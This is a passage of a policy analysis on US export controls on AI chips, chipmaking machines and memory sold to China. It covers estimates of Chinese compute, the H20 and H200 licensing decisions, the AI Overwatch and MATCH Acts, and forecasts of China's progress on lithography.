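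A comparable American total has to be added up company by company. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.2 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, Elon Musk's xAI had another 550,000, and CoreWeave, which rents out chips, had about 850,000. Together these companies had about 15.6 million, not counting smaller American owners.

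| What the comparison counts | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in 2026, Huawei and Nvidia only | 0.88 million | 23 million | 3.8% |
| The same, adding other chipmakers | 1.1 million | 33 million | 3.4% |
| Stock at the end of 2025, legal imports and Chinese chips | 1.4 million | 15.6 million | 9% |
| The same, adding smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 15.6 million | 12% |
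| The same, adding rented chips | 2.8 million | 14.6 million | 19% |

Adding the other chipmakers slightly lowers China's share. Firms such as Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon had together made 29 percent as much compute as Huawei, but Google's and Amazon's chips provided 43 percent as much as Nvidia's at the end of 2025. The second row applies those proportions to 2026, which may understate Google's compute. Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

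Counting the stock of chips instead of output more than doubles China's share, because Chinese companies have bought so many Nvidia chips. Smuggling adds about three percentage points, or four with the higher median in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Renting adds the most, because it also takes chips away from American users. The table counts all the rented chips as American-owned. If American companies own none of them, the last figure is 18 percent. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for China, 1.8 to 4.8 million, would put China's share between 12 and about 35 percent.

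Customs records provide a partial check. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so China's total is about 14 percent of the American one. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but half as many if it is for 8-bit operations.

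ChinaTalk also estimated the total from how much compute China's models need, and again got about 2.8 million. This agreement gives the figure only limited support, because the second method depends on how much of China's equipment is running at any moment. That share could be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent, and each percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000.

China probably has more computing power for running models than any of these totals imply. It bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are slow at arithmetic but have very fast memory. They count as only 224,000 H100s, but an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models, according to ChinaTalk. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's total to about 4.1 million. The extra capacity wouldn't help much with training, but it matters for surveillance, military software and wide use of AI in the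 economy.

The stock is also growing so fast that recent output soon makes up most of it. If China added only its own chips in 2026, its share of the world total would fall from 14 percent to about 7 percent, or to about 9 percent if Nvidia shipped no Rubin chips. China can avoid that only by getting more compute from abroad. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would give it more compute than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

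## Deciding which chips China may buy

A limit on sales has to name either particular chips or a level of performance. BIS has mostly chosen performance, because that also covers chips nobody has designed yet. But Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below the limit. Since December 2025, the US government has also had to decide whether to let China buy a chip that is far above it.

### The October 2022 limit and the H800

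Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS's thresholds were just low enough to cover the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip since 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

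The link threshold made some sense, because slow links hold back training. But it also meant that a chip with slow enough links could have any amount of processing power. Nvidia then made a version of the H100 for China, the H800, with its links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was legal to sell there even though its TPP of about 15,800 was more than three times the limit.

Slower links did hamper Chinese labs somewhat. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, and its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, or 15 percent, for managing communication. They would have needed some of those units for communication even with an H100's faster links.

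### The October 2023 limit and the H20

A year later BIS dropped the link threshold and added performance density, a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify BIS before sending those to China, and BIS could then demand a licence.

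Without the density limit, Nvidia could have cut the H100 into quarters. Each would have had a TPP of just under 4,000, and a buyer could have wired four together. But a quarter of an H100 is as dense as a whole one, so the new rule covered it.

The results for four Nvidia chips are below. TPP here is the 8-bit speed multiplied by eight.

| Chip | 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Area | Density | Under the 2023 limits |
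|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 trillion | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | Licence needed |
| H800 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Licence needed |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | Below every limit |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Licence needed |

The H20's TPP is only 32 points under the 2,400 limit. The chip is an H100-sized piece of silicon with about 85 percent of its arithmetic disabled. The density rule explains why Nvidia didn't make a smaller one, since a chip with the same TPP and an area below 740 square millimetres would have exceeded the density limit of 3.2.

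But neither limit applied to memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100 has. The H20 has 96 gigabytes and reads them at 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes at 3,350 gigabytes a second for the H100.

To write one token for one user, a chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to read all 70 gigabytes. At peak speed, an H20 can do that about 57 times a second, an H100 about 48 times and an H200 about 69 times. Arithmetic is hardly a constraint, since at two operations per parameter even the H20 could handle over 2,000 tokens a second. So the H20, which BIS let through, is faster for a single user than the banned H100.

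A busy service handles many users at once because the chip can read the model's weights once for all of them. The H20 reaches the limit of its computing speed at about 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users, and its lead grows until it is serving nearly 300. But the chip also stores a record of each conversation, which it must read separately for each user, so long conversations favour the H20, which has larger, faster memory.

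The 2023 limit therefore restricted training reasonably well, because a lab would need nearly seven H20s to replace each H100 for that work. It restricted the use of finished models much less. It also did not cap the number of chips sold, so China was able to buy about 1.5 million H20s.

### How Washington came to allow the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration closed the gap by requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed. A few months later it reversed course and allowed sales. But Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy H20s, officially because of security concerns, according to Khawam (2026) in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*. He thinks it more likely that Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers and hold out for something better.

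On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 4,800 gigabytes a second. The decision also covered AMD's MI325X.

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, at about 20,900, only just fits. More powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell line, still face a presumption of denial. The main conditions are:

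- **Volume.** Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States.
- **Supply.** The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders.
- **Buyers.** The exporter must also certify that its Chinese customer checks who uses the chips, so as to keep them from the military.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm each chip's performance before it goes to China.

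The testing condition also helps Washington collect its 25 percent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. But TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for testing, and the government collects the money as an import tariff when they arrive. Critics have questioned whether this is legal.

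The volume condition is loose for a policy of restriction, because it would still let China buy a great deal of compute. Khawam puts the ceiling at nearly 900,000 H200s, which implies American sales of about 1.8 million. He describes that ceiling as roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Epoch's later estimate of Huawei's output is much higher, and by that estimate the ceiling would about equal Huawei's entire production for the year.

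The conditions on buyers are harder to enforce than the one on volume. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that chips can be redirected once inside China, and that the most likely buyers have documented ties to its military. The Defense Department, for example, lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company", a label Tencent disputes. McGuire concluded that no policy could be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that Washington should stop selling AI chips to China altogether.

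### What reached China

Beijing responded to Trump's announcement by calling emergency meetings and telling the big technology companies to pause their orders. It later gave some of them conditional approval, and reportedly required them to buy Chinese chips as well. Washington's terms caused further delays. By July more Chinese buyers had American licences, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible.

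The first sizeable shipments came in the summer. By mid-August, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and a few other companies were expected to get similar amounts, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A full allowance of 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts.

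Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, disclosed the figure on 17 November and said shipments had stopped. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and didn't say whether they would resume.

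Nvidia didn't say how many chips it sold. If all the revenue came from H200s at $25,000 to $35,000 each, which is only a plausible range, it sold about 70,000 to 96,000 of them, around a tenth of what the January rule would have allowed. The American government's quarter of that revenue would be about $600 million.

### The argument for keeping China dependent

As the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips. Chinese developers would keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei would lose the customers it needs to improve. Washington would keep some leverage, and Nvidia would have more money for research. On this view, the controls had given Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon a protected market.

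The claim that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei is the easiest to test. Huawei can lose a sale to Nvidia only if it has a chip to sell, and at present it can't get enough memory to make all the chips it wants. Suppose Chinese companies want three million H100-equivalents in a year and Chinese factories can make 1.1 million. Nvidia could then sell 1.9 million H200s before taking any customers from Chinese chipmakers. Khawam reports that Chinese firms have expressed demand for millions of chips, so demand on this scale is plausible. While chips are this scarce, H200 sales would mostly add to Huawei's sales rather than replace them. Competition from Nvidia could still force Huawei to lower its prices, which would leave Huawei with less money for research.

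The effect on software is a better argument for selling. A lab without enough Nvidia chips has to rewrite its programs for Huawei's and help find and fix the faults in Huawei's software, which it would have little reason to do if it had plenty. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, will presumably improve Huawei's software as they get their models running on the Ascend chips planned for Inner Mongolia. This is a real drawback of the controls, and it would grow over time.

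But Chinese developers don't need H200s to stay on CUDA. At the end of 2025, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips made up about two-thirds of the compute available to China, and nearly all of those chips were presumably American. Selling another 900,000 would strengthen Chinese developers' existing habit of using CUDA.

Selling chips to China gives Washington limited leverage, because the chips China has already bought keep working if Washington blocks further shipments. Washington withheld H20 shipments in April 2025, which gave Beijing a good reason to avoid depending on future ones. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that China would pursue independent innovation even if it bought Nvidia's chips, and that the purpose of importing them was "to catch up better".

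The benefit to research depends on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. If American customers would have bought the same processors and memory, selling to China adds little revenue. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, objects to sales partly because American firms are already waiting for chips. The January rule's supply condition is supposed to prevent sales to China from displacing American orders, but the need to certify supply suggests that there may not be enough for everyone.

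Above all, Washington can't make China dependent on American chips if Beijing refuses to let it happen. Washington offered the H200 for most of a year, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out and told companies buying the rest to buy Chinese chips too. Supporters of selling can reply that this wasn't a fair trial, because the offer came with a tariff, a volume cap and a risk of cancellation. A more generous offer might have worked better, but it would also have sent China a lot more compute.

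### The argument for withholding compute

Opponents of the sales point to China's shortage of advanced chips. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told Congress that access to these chips was the central bottleneck keeping China from overtaking the United States. Chinese researchers have said much the same. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the shortage of compute.

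McGuire's projection of three million H200s shows what unrestricted sales might do. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so three million would more than double the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that China could use at the end of 2025. China's share of the world total would grow by less, because everyone else is buying so many chips. The table below uses Epoch's estimates of 2026 output and ChinaTalk's of the existing stock, and assumes that chips sold to China would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

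| H200s delivered to China in 2026 | Compute available to China | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 million | 7.2% |
| 80,000, close to actual sales | 4.0 million | 7.4% |
| 900,000, the January rule's ceiling | 4.8 million | 8.9% |
| 3 million, McGuire's projection | 6.9 million | 12.8% |

China had about 14 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and its share would have fallen slightly even if it had bought three million H200s. Supporters of the sales could fairly call that a comfortable American lead, but China's labs would have had 77 percent more compute than without the sales. A lab's ability to train a model depends on how many chips it has, regardless of its share of the world's total.

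The January rule would not have allowed China to buy three million H200s, because American customers would have had to buy six million first, and they have largely switched to Blackwell chips. McGuire made his projection before the rule existed, so it is best read as a warning about sales without a volume cap.

Totals also don't show what a single company can do. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example took 26 days to train on 100,000 H100s. One company's full licence would cover enough H200s, which have faster memory, to do the same. With the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance had received by August, the training would take almost nine months.

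This argument doesn't easily explain why Beijing, if compute is what China most lacks, turned down the quickest way to get more. Early in the year, McGuire called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis thought Beijing wanted both its own industry and the best available foreign chips. By November Beijing had held out for eleven months without getting Blackwell, which seems long for a bluff when labs are short of chips. Letting in occasional batches of 10,000 looks more like rationing, meant to relieve the most important companies without taking orders from Huawei.

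Chinese companies have acted as though compute is scarce, though their government has not. They asked for far more H200s than they got, and they rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. On this evidence, Chinese labs do need the chips, as opponents of selling argue, and Beijing will allow fewer purchases than supporters expect. The H200 policy has done little harm or good so far, because sales came to about 0.25% of the compute that the world's chipmakers added in 2026.

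### The AI Overwatch Act

The H200 decision did change the limit itself. A president had moved it by announcement and could move it again for Blackwell. Congress is trying to take back some of that power through the AI Overwatch Act. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in the House, and the committee passed it 42 to 2 in January 2026. In April the Republican Jim Banks introduced a Senate version, with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren among its sponsors.

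The April text of the US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would divide chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse every licence to sell China a chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which would write the administration's own limit from the January rule into law. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000.

For the H200 and other chips below that line, BIS would have to send each proposed licence to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. The Act would also require this review for any data-centre chip with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more. The H20 has nearly three times that bandwidth, so it would need review.

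Congress could block a sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress has reviewed arms sales this way since the 1970s. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against them, none of which stopped a sale. He argues that Congress's real influence comes earlier, when the State Department privately shows the committees a planned sale and usually waits if a senior member objects. It is unclear whether BIS would do the same.

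The required certifications could matter more than the vote. BIS would have to certify, among other things, that a sale would not harm the American advantage over China in total installed computing power. Almost no sale would pass a strict reading of that test, because every chip China buys narrows the gap a little. A looser reading would allow the roughly 80,000 chips Nvidia sold in the autumn, which raised China's share by about 0.2 percentage points.

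To discourage another round of redesigned chips, the April text is stricter on new ones. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 would be refused automatically if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if it exceeded the lower pairs of TPP and density limits from 2023. Somewhat oddly, a new chip with a TPP of 5,000 would be banned outright, while the H200, with three times the processing power, would only go to Congress for review.

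A new chip with exactly the H20's specifications would still fall below all the limits for automatic refusal, although it would go to Congress because of its memory. Nvidia could therefore keep making H20-like chips for China if the administration was willing to license them, so Khawam isn't quite right that nobody could design a chip around the rules again.

The Act would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. BIS could not loosen the technical limits for another two years. Sacks replied "Correct" when asked, in effect, whether the bill was an attack on presidential authority. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and Congress used it in a similar way in the late 1990s, when it moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the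 stricter rules for weapons.

The version that reached the House's defence bill in December covers a shorter period. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If it became law at the end of 2026, the ban could lapse in mid-2028. Huawei's Ascend 970, the first of its chips expected to come close to the B200, is due a few months later. Blackwell would still be better than anything made in China when the ban ran out, and Congress or the next administration would face the H200 argument again over a more powerful chip.

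### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The House approved its first version of this year's bill in July by 216 votes to 212, and Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributes the Democrats' opposition to Trump's war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier, also over the war rather than chips.

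Banks had his measure added to the Senate's bill that month (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced his measure and two related ones as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The other two are the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment.

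Nvidia defeated a similar proposal, the GAIN AI Act, in 2025 with help from the White House, but it was in a much weaker position a year later. At a Senate hearing in early December, lawmakers asked Jensen Huang whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China, and about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under investigation for smuggling. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Huang denied sharing sensitive information, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The Business Times credits the hearing with speeding up all three measures, which Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had cleared for inclusion just before it began. Opponents of sales got their votes because of the scandal, though it bears far more on enforcement than on whether licensed sales of Blackwell would be wise.

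On 8 December the House released a text containing all three, with a vote possible that week. Within hours the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a different text. The two chambers normally agree on one version before either publishes it. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026), quoting Politico, called the split unprecedented, and on the morning of 9 December nobody could explain how the chambers would reconcile the bills. Until both pass the same text and it becomes law, BIS can still move Blackwell chips to case-by-case review by issuing a new rule, without a vote in Congress, as it did for the H200.

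## Restricting chipmaking machines and memory

A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China matters only until Chinese factories can make comparable chips in quantity, which depends largely on the machines and memory they can buy. A lithography machine can print chips for decades, so selling one to China can add far more to its supply than a smuggled processor does.

Suppose an older machine exposes 200 wafers (the silicon discs that chipmakers cut into chips) an hour for 6,000 hours a year, and each wafer of AI processors has to pass through it 40 times. The machine can process 30,000 wafers a year. Huawei's Ascend 950 uses two processor pieces, and if defects are as common as in the earlier phone-chip example, each wafer gives about 50 working pieces of that size. One machine could therefore print the processors for 750,000 chips a year, half of what Huawei will make in 2026. These numbers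 are rough, and making a wafer also requires many other kinds of machine. But AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV

Lithography machines print on a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer. The light and the optics limit how closely the lines can repeat:

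closest spacing = 2 × k × wavelength / aperture

The aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k depends on the process, and engineers struggle to push it much below 0.27. The DUV light SMIC uses has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and gives a spacing of about 77 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and ASML's standard EUV machines reach a spacing of about 26 nanometres.

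The 7 in "7-nanometre" is only a label. The finest lines on such a chip repeat every 30 to 40 nanometres, which is too close together for an immersion machine to print in a single pass. Two passes can bring the spacing down to about 39 nanometres, and four to about 19.

Each pass has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and each can ruin the chip. If a chip has ten layers that need the finest printing, and every pass leaves 99 percent of the chips unharmed, 90 percent survive with one EUV pass per layer, compared with 67 percent with four DUV passes. The DUV method also takes four times as many exposures. At the defect rate in the earlier phone-chip example, only about 18 percent of pieces as large as those in Huawei's 910C would work.

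SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. SMIC has also been trying to make 5-nanometre chips, apparently without a viable yield. It depends on foreign equipment for all of this. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that Chinese firms stockpiled before the restrictions, rather than a domestic breakthrough.

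### Banning machines by type or by factory

Since October 2022 Washington has relied heavily on factory-by-factory rules. An American company may not supply a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, but it can often sell similar tools to a plant that makes chips for cars. This keeps most of the trade going and spares ordinary products. But a Chinese company can move a machine to another plant or change what a plant makes. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports lawmakers' concern that firms such as SMIC and ChangXin buy equipment for older plants and later use it for advanced chips.

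A ban on a type of machine throughout China is much easier to check, because no such machine should enter the country. But it loses suppliers more sales, raises costs for Chinese makers of harmless chips, and leaves the whole Chinese market for that machine to Chinese toolmakers. The best candidates are therefore machines that China can't yet make and that are essential for making advanced chips. Immersion DUV machines meet both conditions, though factories also use them to make many older chips.

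Unlike either of those bans, a ban on parts and servicing would affect the machines already in China. It is probably the strongest measure left. FDD Action (2026) argues that the machines need constant servicing by their makers' engineers, so ending it could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. Chinese factories are preparing for such a ban. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) describes them using independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. A cut-off would probably hurt output and yields well before it stopped production, and Chinese engineers would learn to manage without ASML.

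### Restricting memory

The December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) requires a licence for any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, a limit that every type then in production exceeded. The rule didn't have much immediate effect because Chinese firms bought 13 million stacks in the last few months of 2024, before it applied. Huawei's 910C takes eight stacks, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

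Now that the stockpile is running out, Huawei depends more on ChangXin, whose HBM is about two generations behind the best. SemiAnalysis expects ChangXin to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, six times as many as a year earlier, and 55,000 by the end of 2027. Epoch AI thinks a further tenfold rise between 2026 and 2030 is reasonable.

How fast ChangXin expands depends partly on equipment controls, which have gaps. To stack memory, a manufacturer etches deep holes through each layer, fills them with copper and joins the layers. Epoch AI lists the filling tools as controlled. The controls cover etching tools from Lam Research, an American firm, but not those from Tokyo Electron. Bonding machines, which also matter for Huawei's plan to stack processors, are mostly uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch firm that leads in one type of bonding machine, made 27 percent of its sales in China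 in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

### How TSMC came to make Huawei's processors

China can also get around limits on machines by having a foreign factory make the chips. Despite the 2020 ban on making Huawei's designs, TSMC made nearly three million processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon, that ended up with Huawei. The order came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and Epoch AI puts its value at roughly $500 million, or about $170 a die. If all the dies went into 910Cs and a fifth of the packages failed in assembly, Huawei would get about 880,000 H100-equivalents, as much as its expected output for 2026.

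TSMC was supposed to know its customers, but the order came from Sophgo and didn't name Huawei. TSMC should still have questioned the design, because each die measured about 665 square millimetres, a size typical of data-centre processors, while Sophgo had links to a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. The scheme came to light in October 2024, after the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei product and found silicon made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

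Since January 2025, BIS has required manufacturers to presume that any processor made on a 16-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip. A manufacturer can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if the manufacturer or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The manufacturer estimates the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the density of the process. At about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, one of Huawei's dies has an estimated 60 billion transistors, twice the limit.

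The packaging condition is meant to stop designers from ordering small dies and joining them later in China. The rule still depends on BIS approving the right companies, and an approved designer could act as a front. But a manufacturer can no longer fill an order like Sophgo's just because the customer gives an innocent explanation.

### What the allies control and what they stand to lose

A Chinese factory that can't buy American chipmaking tools can often turn to Dutch or Japanese suppliers. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and it requires licences for advanced immersion machines. Chinese factories can still get one older immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7-nanometre chips with multipatterning. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

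The widest gap between American and allied rules is in servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Dutch and Japanese rules let ASML and Tokyo Electron service equipment in Chinese factories even when they could no longer sell it there. American toolmakers may not service equipment at the advanced plants. South Korea matters mainly for memory, where the restriction comes from Washington, which applies its foreign direct product rule to Samsung and SK Hynix.

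ASML has the most obvious stake, since China provided 41 percent of its system sales in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 the share had fallen to 14 percent, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales, as ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reports. That is 11 to 16 percent of the revenue ASML expects this year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion.

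Morningstar thinks demand is strong enough for ASML to sell most of the machines elsewhere. That would reduce its short-term loss, although it wouldn't replace the income from servicing machines already in China. The longer-term loss could be larger. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment to grow from $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028, and foreign suppliers would leave much of that to Chinese rivals.

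### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) mainly aims to make allies' controls as strict as America's. The version introduced in April would bar immersion DUV machines from China altogether, along with several etching and deposition tools, including those used to make the vertical wires in HBM. It would also cut off nearly all equipment, parts and servicing for China's toolmakers and for plants belonging to SMIC, Huawei, ChangXin and two other chipmakers. Foreign companies' existing factories in China would be exempt from these bans, which would protect Samsung and SK Hynix.

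Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. Washington could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for allies taking verifiable steps. After that, it would impose the controls on their companies directly. For the listed plants, the usual 25 percent allowance for American components would fall to zero, and US officials could presume that any chip inside a machine was made with American technology. Officials could also withhold parts that a foreign toolmaker needs. ASML is exposed because it gets its light sources from Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013.

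The deadline leaves time for the kind of stockpiling that weakened the HBM rule. ASML supplies about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. If a fifth of them went to China, it would receive about 17 more in 240 days, even without rushing to buy. The bill requires officials who grant an extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. The Act would expire after five years, in late 2031 if it passed now.

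The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary", because the Netherlands already has its own rules and agreements. His government also objects on the principle that the Dutch should decide their own export policy. Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's trade commissioner, said allies should agree on controls through consultation. Supporters can fairly answer that, after years of consultation, ASML still services the machines on which SMIC makes Huawei's chips. But coercion would give toolmakers a reason to remove American parts from their machines. It could also alienate the Dutch and Japanese authorities, whose help Washington needs to catch smugglers and front companies.

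The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill, which the House had included in its version of the defence bill. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator who supports limits on chip technology for China, thinks the bill Sjoerdsma opposes is too broad. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Gallego thinks it could slip to 2027 if Congress can't amend it in time.

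### How far China's own machines have got

Chinese toolmakers have done much better at other steps than at lithography. Chinese factories bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. The share was over 40 percent in etching and deposition but 18 percent in lithography, where most of the domestic machines were for older chips and packaging.

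The state-owned company Aishengna makes China's first immersion machines to go into production, Potkin reported in July in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. It reportedly plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing, and many of their critical parts come from Japan. An earlier prototype from one of the teams that Aishengna absorbed resembled a model ASML introduced in 2008. In November another Chinese company, SMEE, claimed that over 90 percent of the key components in its machines were domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how finely or reliably the machines print.

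EUV is much further off. A prototype in Shenzhen has produced EUV light since 2025 but had made no working chips by August 2026. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but people familiar with the project think 2030 is more realistic. One difficulty is the power of the light source. ASML's sources deliver around 600 watts, while a university group in Harbin has reached about 100. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes an even weaker prototype that is three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes a South Korean specialist who suspects such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

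Forecasts differ widely:

| Source of forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS, reported by TrendForce | High-volume production of machines in 2028–31 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale 7-nanometre chipmaking in 2032–38 | Large-scale 5-nanometre chipmaking in 2037–44 |

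Much of the spread comes from forecasting different milestones. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV commercially until 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 and AI Futures Project right about the late 2030s. AI Futures Project assumes that China will take as long as ASML and its customers did. For instance, it matches China's 2025 DUV prototype to ASML's 2007 machines, then adds the eight to 11 years ASML needed to progress from those to 7-nanometre work. It presents the resulting dates as a starting point. China could be faster because it can copy a proven design, hire former ASML engineers and use AI in its research, but its less experienced suppliers and its chipmakers' reluctance to use domestic machines could slow it down.

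Aishengna's machines could matter sooner than their small number suggests. If 25 of them each had a quarter of the output assumed at the start of this section, they could print processors for almost five million Ascend 950s a year, three times Huawei's 2026 production. Nobody has yet shown that the machines can make 7-nanometre chips in a working factory, and for now Japan could delay production by withholding parts.

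## Stopping smuggling and rented access

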